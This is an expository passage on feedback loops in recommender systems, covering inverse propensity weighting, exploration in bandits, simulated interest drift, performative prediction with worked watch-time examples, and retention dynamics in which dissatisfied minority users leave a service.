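The correction in the two-article example has a general form called inverse propensity weighting. An item's propensity p is the probability that the service shows it on a given visit. Each click counts as 1/p clicks, so in round two a click on A counts as 1.25 and a click on B as 5. If the item's true click rate is c, the expected weighted count per visit is

p × c × (1/p) = c

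and the propensity cancels out, provided it is not zero. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this off-policy correction, because it uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform.

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation in their repeated-training condition. They left a full study to later work. They also point out that the exposure loop affects evaluation, because a test on old logs favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. Collaborative filtering, for example, will probably do well on data from MovieLens, which uses it.

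Weighting by views does not remove every effect of the page. If readers look at the second slot half as often as the first, a click there should count double, but the service has to estimate how often they look. Neighbouring items also affect clicks. Suppose B always appears next to a major exclusive, so only 5% of the readers who see B click on it. Dividing clicks by views gives a rate of 5%, which applies to B beside that exclusive but not in general. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls this problem competition, as opposed to overexposure, and cites earlier work in which models of how people choose among the displayed items reduced both problems.

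A service also needs a record of what it showed, and real logs are often incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a personalised news recommender and reports gaps between readers' preferences, what they saw and what they consumed. It gives partial logging of exposure as one possible explanation. The audit covers one platform and has to use clicks as a stand-in for attention.

Even with perfect logs, large weights amplify random variation. If B had received only 1% of the views in round two, it would have had ten views, and each click would have counted as 100. About a third of the time, B would have had no clicks and an estimated click rate of zero.

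### Why unseen items need exploration

If B receives no views, weighting cannot help. It has no clicks to weight, and its true click rate could be 1% or 90%.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the condition precise with a proof. In his model, a deployed predictor can change how often each kind of item appears in the data by any amount without changing the best prediction for any kind, as long as no kind disappears altogether. The proof also assumes a model flexible enough to fit each kind separately. The film service's models A and B were not that flexible, so the mix of films affected their predictions.

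A service that always ranks by its current estimates can permanently stop showing an item. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a classic example of a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest estimated reward. The algorithm tries two options once each, and by bad luck the better one fails and the worse one succeeds. The better option now has an average reward of 0, and the worse one's average will stay above 0 however often it fails later, so the algorithm never tries the better option again.

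*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves that a greedy algorithm in a two-option model eventually stops switching between the options, with probability 1. The estimate for the abandoned option then never changes again, so retraining cannot reveal an error in it. Similarly, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that when retraining leaves a model unchanged, the data the model generates do not refute it, even if a better model exists.

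Exploration supplies the missing data. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an option at random with a small probability and otherwise picks the current best. Random picks also give every item a known propensity (probability of being picked) above zero, which makes weighting possible.

However, exploration can be slow or make recommendations worse. Suppose the film service displays 3,000 home pages an evening, each with three slots, and fills 1% of the slots at random. That makes 90 random slots an evening for 500 films. To estimate a click rate of about 10% with a standard error of two percentage points, the service must show a film 225 times. Doing this for every film would take almost three and a half years, by which time many of them would have left the catalogue. With 10% of the slots it would take about four months, but users would see many more films that the model predicts they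 will dislike. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* suggests concentrating exploration where the system's predictions of what a user will engage with are most uncertain.

Some services may need little deliberate exploration. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that a greedy algorithm gets "free" exploration when it has enough options, and that it is a reasonable choice when time is also short. Roughly, this is because the algorithm switches whenever the leading option does poorly, and with many options it will probably find a good one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that the most notable positive results for greedy algorithms concern linear contextual bandits, where the reward is a linear function of known features. Data from one situation then help predict rewards in others.

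So a film service with many good films and informative genre labels may find something that suits Ana without deliberately exploring. But a good film can still be overlooked if its first few viewers happened to be in a bad mood.

### Why this is at least a bandit problem

Like the film service, the news site records reactions only to what it displays, so it has at least a contextual bandit problem, even if its engineers use only supervised learning. Weighting alone would not establish this, since survey statisticians also weight answers to correct for nonresponse. Unlike them, the news site sets the display probabilities itself, based partly on earlier clicks.

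Exploration involves some foresight, because the site gives up clicks today for better estimates tomorrow. But only the site's knowledge carries over from one day to the next, not any change in its readers. A little more carries over in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where no user chooses an item twice. If Ana chooses her favourite item today, it is no longer an option tomorrow, though her tastes stay the same.

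The claim that recommendations change users is stronger and needs different evidence. Suppose A and B are topics instead of single articles, and after many rounds at 80–20 the site shows both equally often to the same readers. If tastes are fixed, each topic will again get clicks on about 10% of its views, regardless of the past popularity recorded in the log. If repeated exposure has made readers more interested in A, they will click on it more often. Weighting can estimate these new click rates, but it can't reverse the change in readers' interests.

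### Simulated users whose interests change

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) assume that clicks change interests. Their simulation has one user and 100 items. The user's initial interest in each item is a random number between −1 and 1. At each step the system shows five items, and the user clicks on each with a probability that rises with her interest in it, from 50% at an interest of 0 to 73% at 1 and over 99% at 5.

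Each item also has its own step size, a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. A click adds the step size to the user's interest in the item, and the absence of a click subtracts it. If the step size is positive, a click makes the next click more likely, and at the largest step size 100 clicks in a row raise the interest by 1. If it is negative, the user loses interest in the item as she clicks on it.

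Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting values grows without limit. They compared five systems over 5,000 steps and averaged the results of 30 runs. From fastest to slowest drift, the systems were:

| System | How it picks five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every step size and picks the largest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and picks the highest |
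| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from past data and picks the highest |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Adds a bonus for items with little data and tries unseen items first |
| Random | Picks any five |

Under every system except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items.

The Oracle result separates this process from the exposure loop. The Oracle uses the user's exact current interests instead of learning from a log, so its data have no gaps to correct. In the two-article example, exact knowledge of readers' tastes would have removed the false lead at once. Here it speeds up the change in the user's interests, because the system keeps showing the items she is most likely to click, and her clicks strengthen the interests she already has.

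The ordinary Oracle is myopic and picks whatever the user likes best now. The Optimal Oracle may pick items that currently bore her, because her interest in them will grow fastest, and it collects more clicks in the long run. If her interests were fixed, it would gain nothing by picking items that bore her.

Exploration is also a less reliable remedy here. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking made the user's interests drift faster, because it introduced items with larger step sizes, although adding more noise slowed the drift. Even random selection changes the user's interests if the same items keep coming back. Adding new items to the catalogue helped more. When it grew from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 steps, the drift stopped under random selection and almost stopped under UCB. With Thompson sampling, the catalogue had to grow to about 50,000 items, and both Oracles kept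 changing the user's interests at every growth rate tested.

These results depend on the assumption that users respond to clicks in this way, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on real people. They acknowledge that users' interests are hidden and that any practical study would need a good way to measure them. They also treat items and users as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of others.

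*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) adds social ties and psychological tendencies such as confirmation bias, and concludes that echo chambers and homogenisation are inevitable under assumptions it presents as mild. Those assumptions are about how people react to what they see, so they need evidence from real users as much as the 2019 model does.

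## A watch-time predictor that influences what it predicts

Jiang and colleagues modelled one way clicks might change interests. A more general approach considers only what data a service gets back after it deploys a given model, whatever the mechanism. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the research that followed. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Traffic predictions can instead make themselves less accurate, as when drivers jammed the predicted short cut through Los Gatos.

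In a simple enough case, we can calculate where repeated retraining ends up and where a method that accounts for its own influence would end up. Comparing the two helps us judge whether a retrained recommender behaves like a reinforcement-learning system.

### Stable points and optima

The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the basic version, deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the service deployed before.

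Hardt uses the example of a video platform that predicts how many minutes a visitor will spend on a video. The platform displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently, and prominence increases viewing. If the platform predicts f minutes, the expected watch time is

αf* + βf

where f* is something about the video that does not depend on the model, such as its quality. The coefficients α and β are the strengths of the two influences.

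Suppose, for illustration, that αf* is 5 minutes, β is 0.6, and the first model predicts 4 minutes. Visitors then watch for 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.4 minutes on average, so the next model, fitted to the new data, predicts 7.4. The higher prediction moves the video to a better position, and visitors now watch for 9.44 minutes on average.

Perdomo and colleagues' name for this kind of retraining is repeated risk minimisation. In the watch-time example, each round gives

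fₜ₊₁ = αf* + βfₜ

The predictions run 4, 7.4, 9.44, 10.66 and so on, approaching 12.5. Each retraining removes 40% of the remaining distance. The performatively stable point is 12.5, where the prediction is correct, since 5 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 12.5, and retraining leaves it unchanged.

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself. Engineers can check whether a deployed model is stable by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better. Checking whether the deployed model is optimal is harder, because they would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

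### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. First, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number m. Second, the loss must be smooth, meaning that when the data or the parameters change, its slope changes by at most L times as much. Third, the data must not respond too strongly to the model. If changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, then εL/m must be below 1. The distance between two distributions here is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one into the other. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εL/m.

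For squared error, L and m are both 2, so the third condition is that ε is below 1. If the prediction shifts watch times without changing their spread, ε equals the absolute value of β, so the condition holds when β is 0.6 but not when it is 1.1.

| Retraining | β = 0.6 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.1 with penalty δ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| First | 7.40 | 9.40 | 2.94 |
| Second | 9.44 | 15.34 | 2.57 |
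| Third | 10.66 | 21.87 | 2.45 |
| Limit | 12.5 | None | 2.38 |

With a β of 1.1, each additional predicted minute adds 1.1 minutes of viewing. The predictions pass 90 minutes at the tenth retraining and keep growing, although video length would limit real viewing. If the platform capped its predictions at 60 minutes, they would stop growing there, because 60 is the closest permitted value to the 71 minutes that people would watch. The capped model would be stable, but its predictions would be 11 minutes too low.

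Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of δf² to the squared error, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Engineers normally use such penalties to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty weakens the feedback. Retraining converges whenever the size of β is below 1 + δ, so setting δ to 2β is always enough for positive feedback. In the example, δ is then 2.2 and the predictions converge to 2.38 minutes. At that prediction people watch for 7.62 minutes, so the penalty makes retraining converge, but to less than a third of the true value.

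If any one of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Recommenders have similar thresholds. A film that moves from fourth to third place in Ana's ranking appears on her home page, however small the change in its score. Across thousands of users with different scores, though, these jumps partly average out, so the data as a whole may still change smoothly.

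Retraining may also converge when the conditions do not hold. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a credit model using records of 18,357 people, with applicants adjusting three of their ten characteristics to look less risky. A version of retraining that took one gradient step per round, instead of fitting the model fully, converged when applicants responded weakly, although none of the tested response strengths met its theoretical condition. Neither version converged when applicants responded strongly. The records were real, but the simulation assumed how applicants would respond, so it tests the theorem and does not show how borrowers actually behave.

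### What survives strong feedback

Hardt's main result is that the predictions, once they converge, rank videos in the same order as f*, which Hardt calls the stable signal, if α and β are the same for all videos. With the penalty, the prediction for each video converges to αf*/(1 + δ − β), which is then the same multiple of f* for every video.

The result holds even if the signal is weak. Suppose a video's outcome is 10% quality and 90% the model's own prediction. One video has a quality of 0.8 and the other 0.6, but the first model swaps these values. The better video moves into first place at the seventh retraining. Hardt shows that when only the order matters, the platform can also rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. The order then approaches that of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, though stronger feedback slows this down.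 The only exception is when the first model is the exact opposite of the signal.

This result is reassuring only to the extent that its assumptions hold. The calculation uses expected outcomes, so it leaves out sampling noise. It also assumes that every kind of video keeps appearing in the data, as Hardt's earlier result about changes in the mix of items did. Finally, it assumes that quality adds to the outcome. But at the news site with two equally good articles, an article's clicks were its click rate multiplied by its views, and an early false lead did not fade when the site allocated views in proportion to past clicks.

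Videos may also respond differently to prominence. Suppose video A has a stable component of 5 minutes and a β of 0.2, while video B has 4 minutes and a β of 0.6, perhaps because its thumbnail works well at the top of a page. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 6.25 and 10 minutes, so B ranks first despite its weaker signal. Hardt acknowledges that the stable point need not match the signal in such cases. A penalty above 1.2 would put A first, but the engineers would need a reason to prefer that order, since B does get more viewing.

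Prominence is also relative, so raising every prediction by a minute would leave the order, and therefore every user's page, unchanged. In a more realistic version, a video's watch time depends on how far its prediction is above or below the average. Hardt's general theorem allows for such connections between videos. With two videos, stable components of 5 and 4 minutes and a β of 0.6, the predictions settle at 5.75 and 3.25. The order is right, but the gap is 2.5 minutes instead of the 1 minute it would be without the feedback.

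Mathematically, the stable signal is whatever part of watch time does not depend on the model, so it need not be quality. A misleading title that keeps people waiting for something that never happens would count toward it just as much as a good script. The signal would not be stable if recommendations gradually changed what people enjoy.

The recursion also suggests a way to measure a platform's influence on its own data. The first two retrainings changed the prediction by 3.4 and 2.04 minutes, and the ratio 2.04/3.4 = 0.6 is β. Hardt proves that three consecutive models are enough to recover the stable signal, the stable point, and β, even if retraining would diverge.

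This method works only if nothing else changes. Suppose predictions have no effect, but outside interest in a video raises its watch time by half a minute a week. Successive models might predict 5, 5.5 and 6 minutes. The ratio of the changes is 1, so an engineer applying the formula would conclude that the platform had a very strong influence on its viewers. Hardt notes that the method needs further restrictions when the environment drifts. An auditor who has only a series of retrained models therefore can't tell feedback from an outside trend, much as no one could tell from the MovieLens log why ratings had changed.

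### The term that retraining leaves out

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce prediction error. Learning means fitting current conditions better, and steering means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. Retraining also moves the data, but the choice of the next model doesn't take that movement into account.

In the watch-time example, this omission may cost nothing. If watch times vary around their mean with constant variance, the expected squared error after deployment is

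(0.4f − 5)² + variance

because the prediction f differs from the mean, 5 + 0.6f, by 0.4f − 5. The error is lowest at 12.5, so the stable point is also the optimum.

Now suppose that watch times vary less for prominently displayed videos, and that the variance is 10 − 0.32f. This relationship is invented, but it moves the optimum away from the stable point, to 13.5. People then watch for 13.1 minutes on average, so the prediction is 0.4 minutes too high, but the lower variance reduces the expected loss by more than this error adds. The expected loss is 5.84, compared with 6 at the stable point.

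Retraining still stops at 12.5, because the best fit to the data is their mean, and the mean has not changed. If the engineers deployed 13.5 by hand, the next two retrainings would lower it to 13.1 and then 12.86, and later ones would return it to 12.5. The engineers would also have trouble noticing that 13.5 was better, because its loss is 7 on data collected while 12.5 was in use and falls to 5.84 only after 13.5 is deployed.

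Clicks have this property without any special assumption, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the forecast is 0.5 + θ and the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, the stable forecast is 75%, which is correct. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 83%, although the outcome then occurs only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds.

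The omission is easiest to see in the gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ alters the expected loss. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, a 2025 paper, writes out the derivation. If z is a data point, ℓ(z; θ) its loss and p(z; θ) its probability when θ is in use, the gradient is

E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

The first term, the fitting term, is the effect of changing the predictions while the data stay as they are. The second is the effect of changing the data. It weights the loss of each outcome by how much more or less likely that outcome becomes as θ changes. For the version with variable noise, the values are:

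| Prediction | Fitting term | Effect through the data | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.80 | 3.76 | −3.04 |
| 12.5 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 13.5 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

A negative gradient means a higher prediction would reduce the loss. Retraining stops when the fitting term is zero, even though the full gradient at 12.5 is still negative.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes retraining by small steps as gradient descent with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat part of a formula as constant when differentiating it. A real service doesn't need this instruction, because last week's log is already a fixed file when training starts, and the training program cannot calculate how the file would have differed under another model.

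### How a policy-gradient method differs

The second term has the same form as the gradient in REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that increases its expected reward. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses a REINFORCE-style estimate of this term to search for the optimum instead of the stable point.

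The match is not perfect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm that picks actions at random knows the probability of each pick and needs no formula for how the environment responds. Here, p describes viewers' behaviour, which the platform does not know, so Izzo and colleagues estimate how the data change with θ by comparing the results of past deployments. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) instead writes each data point as a function of θ and some fixed noise. In the watch-time example with constant noise, each watch time would be 5 + 0.6f plus a random amount, so the formula shows the effect of f.

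*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the two terms separately and measures the response by changing the parameters slightly in both directions. For example, suppose the platform predicts 12 minutes for a random half of its visitors and 13 for the other half. With the variable noise, the expected losses are 6.20 and 5.88, so the slope is −0.32 and the platform should raise its prediction. Retraining separately on each half would give 12.2 and 12.8, both closer to 12.5, and would give no reason to go further.

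Such estimates need a lot of data. If watch times are normally distributed, the platform would need about 14,000 views in each half to measure the difference in loss with a standard error of 0.1. A company could also recover the missing incentive without calculating a gradient, by repeatedly keeping whichever model performed best in deployment.

Everything so far assumes that the platform wants accurate predictions. If it wants to maximise watch time instead, it gains by raising f, because in this formula the expected watch time, 5 + 0.6f, rises with f without limit. At an f of 30, people watch for 23 minutes. The prediction is 7 minutes too high, but its accuracy is irrelevant to this goal, because f only controls prominence. In practice, the page limits these gains because it has only one top position. If two videos compete for prominence and respond to it equally, promoting one adds as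 many minutes to its watch time as it takes from the other's, so the total doesn't change. The platform can then increase total watch time only by promoting videos that respond more strongly.

A retrained predictor of watch time and a reinforcement-learning system that maximises watch time can start with the same viewers and the same predictions, then move in opposite directions. With a β of 0.6, retraining would lower a prediction of 20 minutes to 17, because people watch for 17 minutes, whereas the reinforcement-learning system would raise it. Although both systems affect their viewers, an engineer who expected the predictor to behave like the reinforcement-learning system would get the direction of its next update wrong.

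How much a company could gain by steering depends on its position in the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, this measure limits how far an ordinary supervised model's loss can exceed the optimum. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalisation increases it, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. For a site like MovieLens, the neglected term is therefore probably small.

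### How close is a stable point to the optimum?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the loss is strongly convex and doesn't react too sharply to changes in the data, all stable points and optima lie near each other. The maximum distance between them is proportional to ε, so retraining loses little if users respond weakly. However, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* that a stable point's loss can still be far from optimal.

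A stable prediction can even be the worst choice available. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions earlier work with examples in which stable models have the highest possible loss after deployment. The watch-time model can produce such a case. Suppose the noise variance is 10 at a prediction of 12.5 and falls by a quarter of the squared distance in either direction. Retraining still converges to 12.5, where the loss is 10, but every other prediction between 7.5 and 17.5 has a lower loss. The example is contrived, and a real service seems unlikely to face such an extreme case, but it shows that convergence alone is no evidence of a low loss.

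### Stability without assumptions about users

Farina and Perdomo's own result does not require users to respond weakly. It concerns online algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. An online algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss is eventually no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Common methods such as gradient descent have this property when the loss is convex and the parameters stay bounded.

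Their theorem covers any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss. Suppose a service stores every model the algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower expected loss on the data the mixture produces. Any remaining gap in loss shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, roughly in proportion to 1/T for strongly convex losses. The theorem requires no assumption about how people respond, and a version of it holds when several services learn from the same population.

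In the example with the threshold at a half, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 if the engineers train only on the latest data. But if they train on all data since the beginning, the predictions run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and approach a half, which is also the optimum. The old data keep the model from overreacting to the latest round. The film service, which retrains each Sunday on one week of ratings, could get some of this benefit by keeping earlier weeks in the training set.

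Allowing a mixture matters because a single stable model may not exist, as in the threshold example. Farina and Perdomo note that even when one exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if people respond strongly.

The guarantee also compares the mixture with other models only on the data the mixture produced, not on the data those models would have produced. An algorithm can therefore have no regret in this sense even when a different model would have led to much better results. The theorem extends what we know about where learning algorithms settle, but it doesn't add the missing term to their updates.

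### Viewers who respond gradually

The basic distribution map depends only on the current predictor, but people usually need time to react. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music platform, where a listener's behaviour depends on the whole history of recommendations, not just the latest playlist. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed a simple model of this in 2022, in which the data distribution moves part of the way each round from its previous state towards the one that the current predictor would eventually produce.

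Suppose watch time moves each week a quarter of the way toward the level it would reach immediately in the memoryless version. Visitors initially watch for 4 minutes, the first model predicts 4, and β is 0.6. In the memoryless version, watch time would jump to 7.4 minutes. Now it rises to 4.85 in the first week, and the next three retrained models predict 4.85, 5.62 and 6.30. The predictions still approach 12.5, but each retraining removes 10% of the remaining distance instead of 40%. It takes 27 retrainings instead of 6 to get within half a minute of 12.5.

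Gradual responses also make influence harder to measure. The ratio of successive changes is now 0.9, which combines the viewers' response with their inertia, so Hardt's formula would overestimate β. A one-week experiment would underestimate it by three quarters. If the platform predicted 12 minutes for half of its visitors and 13 for the others, their watch times would eventually differ by 0.6 minutes, but by only 0.15 after one week.

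Memory also changes the kind of problem the platform faces. Without it, each model's expected loss is the same whenever the platform deploys it, so choosing among models is a bandit problem. This problem is easier than the usual bandit problem because the platform sees the whole data distribution after each deployment and can calculate how other models would have done on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe algorithms that use this information to rule out some models without ever deploying them. With memory, this week's model changes the population that next week's model will start with, which makes the choice a full reinforcement-learning problem. A longer horizon can then be useful. For example, a platform might accept a higher loss for several weeks while viewers move towards habits that are easier to predict.

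Retraining involves no such planning. Perdomo and colleagues suggest viewing it as off-policy learning, in which an agent collects a batch of data under one policy and then finds the best policy for that batch. But the new model is again fitted to data that it does not influence. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to populations with memory. The guarantee is again that, on average, no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that actually arose. It remains open whether another sequence of models would have led to a better population.

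### Accurate predictions and viewers' welfare

Convergence does not show that a recommender has found out what people want. In the watch-time example, the first model leads to 7.4 minutes of viewing and the stable model to 12.5. The video is the same, so the extra 5.1 minutes come entirely from how the platform displays it. Visitors may be glad that the platform made the video easier to find, or they may regret the time. Either way, the squared error is the same, and retraining would converge to the same point.

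Reaching the performative optimum would not necessarily make people more satisfied either. In the version with variable noise, 13.5 is better than 12.5 only because people behave more predictably there.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about lending. A default costs the lender money, but it also leaves the borrower poorer, and a model of default risk normally leaves out the second effect. They cite research in which standard fairness constraints, which require a model to treat groups equally by some statistical measure, did not necessarily help a disadvantaged group in the long run. To show this, the researchers had to model borrowers' later circumstances separately from predictive accuracy.

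A video platform would need evidence besides watch time, such as surveys or experiments that track whether people are still content months later. Its log records only the visits that happen, so its watch-time predictions could stay accurate while dissatisfied viewers stopped coming.

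## A service whose dissatisfied users leave

When dissatisfied viewers stop using a video platform, its training data change even if nobody's tastes do. The service itself causes this composition shift, a pattern that *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) calls "performative retention dynamics". The state is the user population, as in Gilbert and colleagues' account of repeated retraining, and here it changes according to who stays.

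### Sixty users and forty users

Suppose a service has 100 users and describes each piece of content by a single number. Sixty users want content at 0 and forty want content at 1. The service can't tell the two groups apart, so it fits one value, the average of what its current users want, and gives everyone content at that value. A user's error is the squared distance between that value and what the user wants. After each round, the fraction of each group that stays is one minus that group's error, and nobody new joins.

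The first value is 0.4. The larger group's error is 0.4² = 0.16, so it keeps 84% of its members. The smaller group's error is 0.6² = 0.36, so it keeps 64%. The service then refits to the 76 users who remain. (Fractions of a person are averages.)

| | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want 0 | 60 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 42.0 |
| Users who want 1 | 40 | 25.6 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
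| Total | 100 | 76.0 | 59.0 | 48.2 |
| Fitted value | 0.400 | 0.337 | 0.243 | 0.127 |
| Average error, current users | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.111 |
| Average error, original 100 users | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.265 | 0.314 |

Over three rounds, the average error falls by more than half, and the number of users also falls. If the process continues, the smaller group disappears, about 41 of the original 60 users remain, and the error approaches zero.

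The metric improves because it covers only the remaining users, and those with the largest errors are the most likely to leave. About three quarters of the first improvement comes before any retraining. The old value of 0.4 has an average error of 0.227 on the 76 users who remain. Retraining lowers this to 0.223 but raises the smaller group's error from 0.36 to 0.44, so more of them leave in the next round. The fit for the original 100 users gets steadily worse.

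A count of active users would reveal the problem here, but newcomers could hide it. If 24 people who want content at 0 joined in the first round, the count would stay at 100 and the average error would fall to 0.19. A company that compared models by this error alone could favour models that drive people away.

The data also depend on when the service deploys a model. With a value of 0.4, the average error is 0.24 on the original users but 0.209 on those who remain after two rounds.

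Earlier models affect which users remain, so the service faces a reinforcement-learning problem even though it uses ordinary supervised learning. In this example, its method also happens to match a myopic reinforcement-learning system. The number of users who stay is the current total minus the sum of the errors, so the value with the lowest average error also keeps the most users for the next round.

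Planning further ahead changes the service's choice but doesn't help the minority. If the service offers content at 0 from the start, it loses the forty users in the minority but keeps the other sixty for good. Repeated retraining leaves 59 users after two rounds and 48 after three. A system that maximised the number of users three rounds ahead would therefore abandon the minority immediately, so planning for retention helps a minority only if the planner has some reason to keep it.

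### When a fair starting point is unstable

The example simplifies a model from Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their update rule for the expected number of users λ in group k is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of the group that stays, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The function ν falls as the loss rises. In the example above, ν(R) is 1 − R and bₖ is 0.

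Hashimoto and colleagues show that one group can become a minority and lose out even if the groups start with equal sizes and equal losses. In one case, half of the users want −1, half want 1, and the fraction that stays is e to the power of minus the squared error. The fitted value is 0, so each group loses about 63% of its members per round, and equal numbers of newcomers replace them. This lasts only if the groups stay exactly equal. Under the update rule, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round, because the fitted value shifts toward the larger group and this increases the imbalance by more than the newcomers reduce it. Over time, the value moves to what the larger group wants.

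The outcome depends on how much improving the service for one group worsens it for the other, and on how readily people leave. If both groups wanted the same content, there would be no conflict. If the service fitted the median instead of the mean, the balance would be even more fragile, because one extra user on either side would move the fitted value all the way to that side. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can make the balance stable in that case.

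They also simulated a classification task with two groups of 1,000 users, each gaining 1,000 newcomers per round. One rule could classify both groups accurately, but the best rule for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. Under ordinary retraining, accuracy was at first high and similar for both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

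### A remedy that changes the loss

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for the rest, so badly served users count for much more. Engineers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they must assume a minimum size for the smallest group.

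In the simulated classification task, this method kept accuracy at about 80%. In the example with sixty and forty users, it would give 0.5 if the engineers allowed for a group as small as 40%. Both groups would then lose a quarter of their members each round, so their shares of the total would stay the same. After three rounds, 25.3 and 16.9 users would remain. The smaller group would do much better than under ordinary retraining, but the total would be 42.2 instead of 48.2.

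Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on people by building an autocomplete system from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five models with the usual method and five with the robust one, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and reported whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used 1,000 people's responses to estimate how satisfaction and retention depended on the training mix, then simulated the rounds.

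The robust method raised the minority dialect's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority. This is evidence that people's willingness to continue varies with the training method. But nobody left a service, and the participants typed tweets the researchers assigned, so they may not have spoken the dialect themselves. Hashimoto and colleagues considered a fully online experiment too expensive.

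The method also cannot reliably distinguish a neglected minority from noise or sabotage, since both produce large losses. The paper that introduced it describes it as unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or criminal justice, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

Still, the remedy involves no planning. The service still fits each model to current data, but with a different loss. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the worst group's loss stays low enough in every round, and enough new users from each group keep arriving, no group's share falls below the assumed minimum. A service can control this long-term effect on its population without estimating future reward.

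### How large can a majority become?

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold for when a niche group disappears. Its model assumes two groups of users, one with popular tastes and one with niche ones. The recommender has to infer each visitor's group from a list of features. Members of the visitor's group become more likely to visit in future after a correct guess and less likely after a wrong one.

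Under these assumptions, the service never loses both groups, because a model that did worse than chance on both would not be the best fit. But when the features of the two groups partly overlap, all niche users leave once the popular group's share of users exceeds a critical value, which depends on how well the features distinguish the groups. In the main simulation that value was 0.35, so the niche group disappeared when the groups were equal in size, and both survived when the popular group made up only a quarter of users. The niche group, which is the minority in the model's sense, therefore need not have fewer users than the popular group.

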